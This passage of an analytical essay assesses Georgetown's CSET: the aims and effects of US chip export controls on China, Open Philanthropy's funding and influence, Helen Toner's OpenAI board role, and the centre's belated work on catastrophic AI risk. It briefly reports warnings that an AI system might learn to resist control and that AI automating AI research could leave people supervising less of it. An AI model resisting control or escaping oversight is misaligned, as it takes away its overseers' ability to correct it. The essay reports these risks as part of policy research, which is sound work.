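The success of the controls is hard to judge because, as Toner told 80,000 Hours, there was never much agreement on what they were for. Officials first spoke of military uses and human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that drones and other weapons mostly use small onboard chips, and that image and speech recognition don't need huge data centres. The stated purpose then became stopping China from building very advanced AI, which Toner thinks makes the most sense. It changed again under the second Trump administration, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as a larger American share of the chip market. By that measure, every sale to China is a gain. Toner blames the confusion partly on the complexity of AI and partly on a political mood in which hurting China was one of the few things people could agree on.

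If the aim was to hold back Chinese chipmaking, the results are mixed. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, well past the 14 nm threshold. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC did this without EUV, by splitting each complex pattern into simpler ones and exposing them one after another on older lithography machines. This fits CSET's argument, since Khan had written in 2021 that losing EUV would limit China to 7 nm, which is why he wanted to ban the older immersion machines too. China had also bought far more equipment than its market needed because it expected tighter controls. Toner adds that officials have granted many equipment licences that puzzle her colleagues, while most of the attention went to the argument over chips.

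IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* still says that the equipment controls have significantly set back China's efforts to make AI chips. Khan forecast that China would need at least a decade to build commercial EUV machines. That decade ends in 2031, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

If the controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI, the best-known evidence against their success is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. Davis wrote in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025) that it matched or beat American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and money. He thinks the controls pushed Chinese researchers to look for more efficient methods, and that CSET's alumni had therefore "bet on the wrong horse" by putting computing power first. He may be right about the incentive, though he presents it as a widespread suspicion,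 not an established fact. Even if he is, it doesn't follow that putting computing power first was a mistake, because a developer with efficient methods can still do more with more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* defends the controls on the grounds that they should widen the gap in total computing power between the United States and China, and one efficient model can't show whether they have.

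Leaks are a more serious problem. CNAS (2023) considered the controls too leaky to reliably restrain risky AI, since buyers could smuggle chips or rent them legally through the cloud. Khan had pointed out the cloud loophole two years earlier. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) discusses CoCom, the system that the United States and its allies used to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. Khan meant his narrow list to avoid this sort of growth, but CSET had no power to keep it narrow.

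The policy on chips has since loosened. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would probably come to see him again about selling China a weaker version of a next-generation chip. A former official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) said that export controls "aren't in vogue". China barred its companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was considering allowing. Toner thought this might be a bargaining move, and noticed that Americans had reacted by wanting to let China buy the chips.

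*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the conditions under which exporters could apply for licences by February 2026. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not materially delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that total shipments to China would not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to American users. They also had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

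These terms are closer to what Khan recommended in 2021 than the 2022 ban was, because they allow commercial sales and try to screen out the military. They also bring back the problem that led officials to abandon screening. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it very difficult to verify inside China how a buyer means to use the chips. Khan's plan also relied on strict equipment controls to keep China dependent, and Toner says the government has enforced those controls poorly.

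Members of Congress, by contrast, pushed for tighter rules in 2026. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills that would strengthen the controls: the MATCH, Remote Access Security, Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH Acts. In June, members of both parties were working on export-control legislation amid reports that large quantities of advanced American AI technology had reached China through smuggling and loopholes.

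### The arms race objection

A partly effective policy could still be harmful in the view of a funder worried that the pursuit of superiority would make AI more dangerous. Davis argues that the controls raised tensions, drew retaliation and sped up the Chinese development they were supposed to slow. CSIS found the policy coherent and described its intent towards large parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill", and Chinese officials could reasonably have read it the same way.

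Transformer's article adds that the race may be based on a misreading of China. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the full range of human abilities. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that American talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. The complaint concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so it is better evidence against the language of a race than against the 2022 controls.

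Toner replies that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut it off, and that the measures against ZTE and Huawei had confirmed this. She therefore thinks the equipment controls changed little. She considers the effect of the chip controls more debatable, and China's first reaction mild. She is defending her own centre's work, but China's stockpiling of equipment before October 2022 supports her account of what it expected. Her claim that the equipment controls in particular provoked little response is harder to test because the US government announced both sets of controls on the same day. The equipment rules also threatened to close SMIC's most advanced production line.

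China eventually retaliated with export controls, which Davis lists among the drawbacks of the American policy. In 2021, Khan had named rare earths and gallium as the materials China was most likely to restrict, but he thought drastic action unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of China. Washington did not follow his advice to reduce the risk of retaliation by targeting its chip controls narrowly.

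CSET's defenders can also say that the centre corrected exaggerated views of China's strength. Khan and Flynn showed how little advanced chipmaking capacity China had, and Flynn told officials that leadership in AI was America's to lose. He also argued against controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets, because such controls would have spread the conflict into open research. This advice was calming in some respects, but the evidence that China depended on foreign chipmaking machines also showed where export controls could hurt it.

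The best safety argument for the controls appears in a short passage of Khan's 2021 report. He proposed that the United States and its allies track who buys large numbers of AI chips, and withhold chips from anyone whose unsafe development could start a race to the bottom. Governments could then use access to chips to enforce caution. CNAS warned in 2023 that the blanket ban could use up this leverage by giving the rest of the world a reason to build a supply chain without American companies.

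Even if the controls slowed China, they would reduce the danger only if the United States used the extra time to make its own systems safer. The October 2022 rules placed no safety duties on American AI companies. By 2025 the industry was using the race with China as one of its main arguments against such duties, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers in pursuit of global dominance.

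## What the funding source and the security framing cost

Critics could fault CSET either for bringing its donor's worries about AI catastrophe into government or for bringing too few of them.

### The donor's network

Politico set out the first complaint in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI development, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

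Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential risk would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that licensing rules would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. These answers address financial motives, but a funder can favour a company's view of policy without profiting from it.

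Politico wrote much less about CSET. It reported that Open Philanthropy funded the centre "almost entirely", that some Horizon fellows worked there, and that its experts had testified about existential risk. Dewey Murdick, then the director, had spoken to Congress about AI's long-term risks. Tessa Baker, a CSET spokesperson, replied that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing.

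Horizon and CSET are easy to confuse. They share a donor, and Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But Horizon pays people who work inside a legislator's office and may help draft bills, whereas CSET mainly publishes research under its own name, which officials are free to ignore. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on issues in which their funder has an interest. His objection applies directly to Horizon, which replies that the host offices direct the fellows' work. It applies to CSET only where its own staff have taken government fellowships, as some had by 2021.

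Later critics targeted the whole network. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published by Semafor in the same month as the Politico article, Matsakis (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. She linked most of Washington's newest AI think tanks to effective altruism. The founder of one, a former effective altruism organiser, was trying to distance himself from the movement after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been one of its biggest backers. Matsakis did not mention CSET, which had never built its identity around the movement and so had less to distance itself from.

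The harshest attack came in November 2025, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors, according to the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He drew on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called Open Philanthropy by far the largest of these donors. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised.

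Sacks's explanation of the poll is weak. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors paid to spread. Sacks was still a problem for CSET, because the president's adviser on AI was now attacking the donor that had supplied most of the center's money.

### What a reader could find out

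Open Philanthropy published the 2019 grant and its motive at the start. CSET staff reviewed the funder's notice of the January 2021 grant before it went online, and CSET's donor list has Open Philanthropy alone in the top bracket. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden", but that is a poor description of CSET.

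The documents that officials read disclose less about funding. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) thank their reviewers but do not name a funder. A congressional aide who receives either report by email has to look up who paid for it, and a legislator listening to a CSET witness depends on the witness or on staff for the same information. A sentence naming the funder in each report would solve most of this problem.

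CSET's rules on personal interests have a similar gap. Employees must tell their managers about outside roles that overlap with their work, and CSET reviews these declarations regularly and whenever a new project begins. It can then add a disclosure to a report or take someone off the project. But the declarations are kept internally, so outsiders see only what CSET chooses to publish.

### Did the findings follow the donor?

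CSET's reports do not fit well with the critics' two specific fears, that Open Philanthropy's grantees would neglect present harms and would push for licensing. Arnold and Toner open with false arrests caused by facial recognition, and their first scenario is a skin cancer app that misses the disease in Black users. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on records of hundreds of real incidents. When Toner and colleagues wrote about the most advanced systems in 2026, they discussed ways to get information from AI companies and left open whether disclosure should be compulsory, but they did not propose licensing.

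Some of CSET's conclusions are close to the donor's concerns. Arnold and Toner wanted the government to pay for AI safety research, and many effective altruists support export controls on chips, though CSET's own advice on chips was narrower than the policy that followed. This agreement doesn't show that the donor asked for anything. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion. The employee refused, for fear that grantees would tailor their views to it. The researcher described this in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

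The anecdote concerns a different grantee, but it suggests where to look for Open Philanthropy's influence on CSET. That influence came through the choice of people, and it was public from the first day. Open Philanthropy had backed a founding director who broadly shared its outlook, and one of its own former analysts helped set up the centre, so it had little need to steer CSET's reports.

### The OpenAI board

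Toner also served unpaid and part-time on OpenAI's nonprofit board for two years while working at CSET. In November 2023, a month after the Politico article, she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The attempt failed, and much of the technology industry condemned it.

Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people in Washington had been more sympathetic. She thought they were less inclined to treat a founder as a genius whom the board should cheer on, or to assume that companies do the right thing. They also had different expectations about how much anyone can reveal about a sensitive dispute. She thought it mattered most that she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so people in Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation. She still met people in Washington who knew CSET's work but had never heard of her.

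Events since then are consistent with her account. She testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee on trade secrets and AI in 2025, and before the full Senate committee the following year. Georgetown put her in charge of the centre, and its dean, Joel Hellman, called her "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up", according to CSET. But Hellman is her employer, and the minority party usually chooses some of a committee's witnesses, so an invitation may reflect the wishes of only one party. The evidence shows that the affair did not shut her out of Washington, but there is much less evidence of what officials thought of the decision itself.

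She was protected partly because her salary came from a university centre that the technology industry did not fund. CSET's donor list now includes Google.org, Microsoft, Nvidia and the AI safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most of these gifts are small, but a centre that replaced a philanthropic funder with AI companies would leave its staff more exposed if one of them angered a chief executive.

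### Too little about catastrophe

The opposite complaint draws on Toner's own description of her colleagues. In 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told her that CSET had been early on chip controls but had published nothing in the style of "AI will arrive in 2027". She answered that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team was "not 'AGI-pilled'", meaning not convinced that AI matching human abilities is near and will change everything. CSET had done a lot of work on scaling (how AI improves with more computing power and data) and on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), but she said it was only then hiring someone to work on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

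Open Philanthropy ranked catastrophic AI risk among its highest priorities and had by then committed about $100 million over more than six years, so it could reasonably have expected such a post sooner.

CSET had addressed the danger, however. Arnold and Toner sorted AI failures into three types, using a framework from DeepMind's safety team. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal that differs subtly from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot properly monitor or control it. In one of their scenarios, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a missile launch and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike.

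This is the kind of accident the funder feared, described in terms a defence official would recognise. *National Defense* magazine interviewed Toner about the brief, according to CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare*. The brief named competitive pressure as a cause of accidents and suggested working with China to prevent them. It even warned that an AI system might learn to resist control. But its scenarios go no further than disasters caused by one flawed system. None involves humanity losing control of AI altogether, the outcome that distinguishes existential risk from other accidents.

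CSET addressed that outcome directly in January 2026 with *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a closed workshop the previous July. Staff from leading AI companies met there with forecasters, officials and academics to discuss AI systems that do AI research. Toner and colleagues warn that people will understand and supervise less of the research as AI takes over more of it, and will have less time to react as progress speeds up. In the extreme case, each generation of AI builds a better one, faster and faster, while the public sees little until the resulting systems leave the company.

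The participants disagreed about how likely this was. Some expected rapid automation, and others expected an early plateau. They doubted that new data would settle the matter, because the two camps made different assumptions about how research works. They broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" was possible and that governments should start preparing. Suggested measures included reporting on how companies use AI internally, whistleblower protections, and emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. CSET noted in *1 big thing* (2026) and *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) that Axios covered the report in a newsletter and that TIME quoted Toner on the subject in August.

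The centre did eventually get to the subject. Whether it should have done so earlier depends on how cautious warnings affect the way people receive urgent ones. Yudkowsky's post is about Open Philanthropy's own forecasts rather than CSET, but the argument carries over. He believes that around 2020 the funder based its decisions on estimates that human-level AI was probably about 30 years away and that the risk of catastrophe was around 5%. Worse, in his view, it put its reputation behind these figures at the expense of more alarming ones that he considers saner. He compares this to a sinking steamship on which one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. Then someone in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the week, and some chance after that of harm worth attention.

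The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied to Yudkowsky that those were roughly Open Philanthropy's beliefs at the time, but denied that it had set out to promote them. The researcher added that Open Philanthropy had acted on the chance of human-level AI within two decades when almost nobody else did. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential. They feared that others would hear that AI was important without grasping that it was dangerous.

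Georgetown's name and a staff of former security officials gave CSET credibility, but it mostly discussed other subjects instead of disputing warnings about AI catastrophe. *AI Accidents* does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also funded more outspoken groups, including $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

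CSET's best defence is that officials in 2019 would not have listened to warnings about human extinction from AI. Security officials were already disregarding what AI specialists told them about a race with China. Toner told 80,000 Hours that even in 2025 governments barely agreed on whether superintelligence was possible, let alone close. A new centre that began with such warnings would probably have lost its audience before it published anything on chips.

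The defence is much weaker from 2023 onward, after ChatGPT's release. In September of that year, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND, which Matheny led by then, had taken Open Philanthropy's money to study the dangers of advanced AI, and Matheny himself recommended licensing to Congress. This drew suspicion to RAND. Politico reported that Alstott had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the plan was unfinished.

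CSET had the staff and access to do something similar, and Murdick's testimony shows that it could raise the subject and remain welcome. Toner explains the wait by saying that the gap between systems researchers can test and hypothetical future ones had only recently become small enough for the centre's evidence-based methods. That explanation has some merit, but the centre had also hired for expertise in China, intelligence and defence, and analysts who do not expect very powerful AI soon are unlikely to propose studying it. Toner herself thinks uneven progress is more likely than a sudden takeoff. The clearest drawback of the security framing was the delay of two years or so after ChatGPT, probably caused more by the people the framing attracted than by any decision to keep quiet.

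### Access and money after January 2025

Congress kept listening to CSET after Donald Trump returned to office. Besides Toner's appearances, William Hannas testified to the Senate small business committee in July 2025 on Chinese technology transfer, and the Republican chairman of the House China committee spoke at CSET's October conference. CSET's annual report for 2025 also says the centre briefed national security agencies and directly informed the Pentagon's AI policies, but it doesn't name any of those policies.

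The centre could disagree with the administration in public. Its researchers praised parts of the Trump AI Action Plan, which they said matched their earlier recommendations, but argued in The Hill against a federal ban on state AI laws. Its ties to the White House look weaker than under President Biden, when several former staff held senior posts there. The best-known member of its new advisory board, Alan Estevez, ran export controls for Biden. Sacks's definition of success in the chip market contradicted CSET's work. The security framing seems to have helped the centre keep its access to Congress, where both parties still worried about China, but to have helped less with an administration that wanted to sell China chips.

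CSET has found Open Philanthropy's money harder to replace than access. Newer donors such as the Musk Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation make it difficult to call CSET the instrument of one movement, but a typical grant is small. In October 2024 the Hewlett Foundation gave $275,000 for a year's general support, less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave in an average year. CSET now also runs a membership programme, open to companies, that offers closer contact with its experts.

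Researchers have begun to take on fundraising as well. Under the original grant they could ignore sponsors and choose the most important questions. In September 2026 the centre advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to lead its work on military AI. The duties include helping with proposals, reporting to funders and meeting prospective funders.
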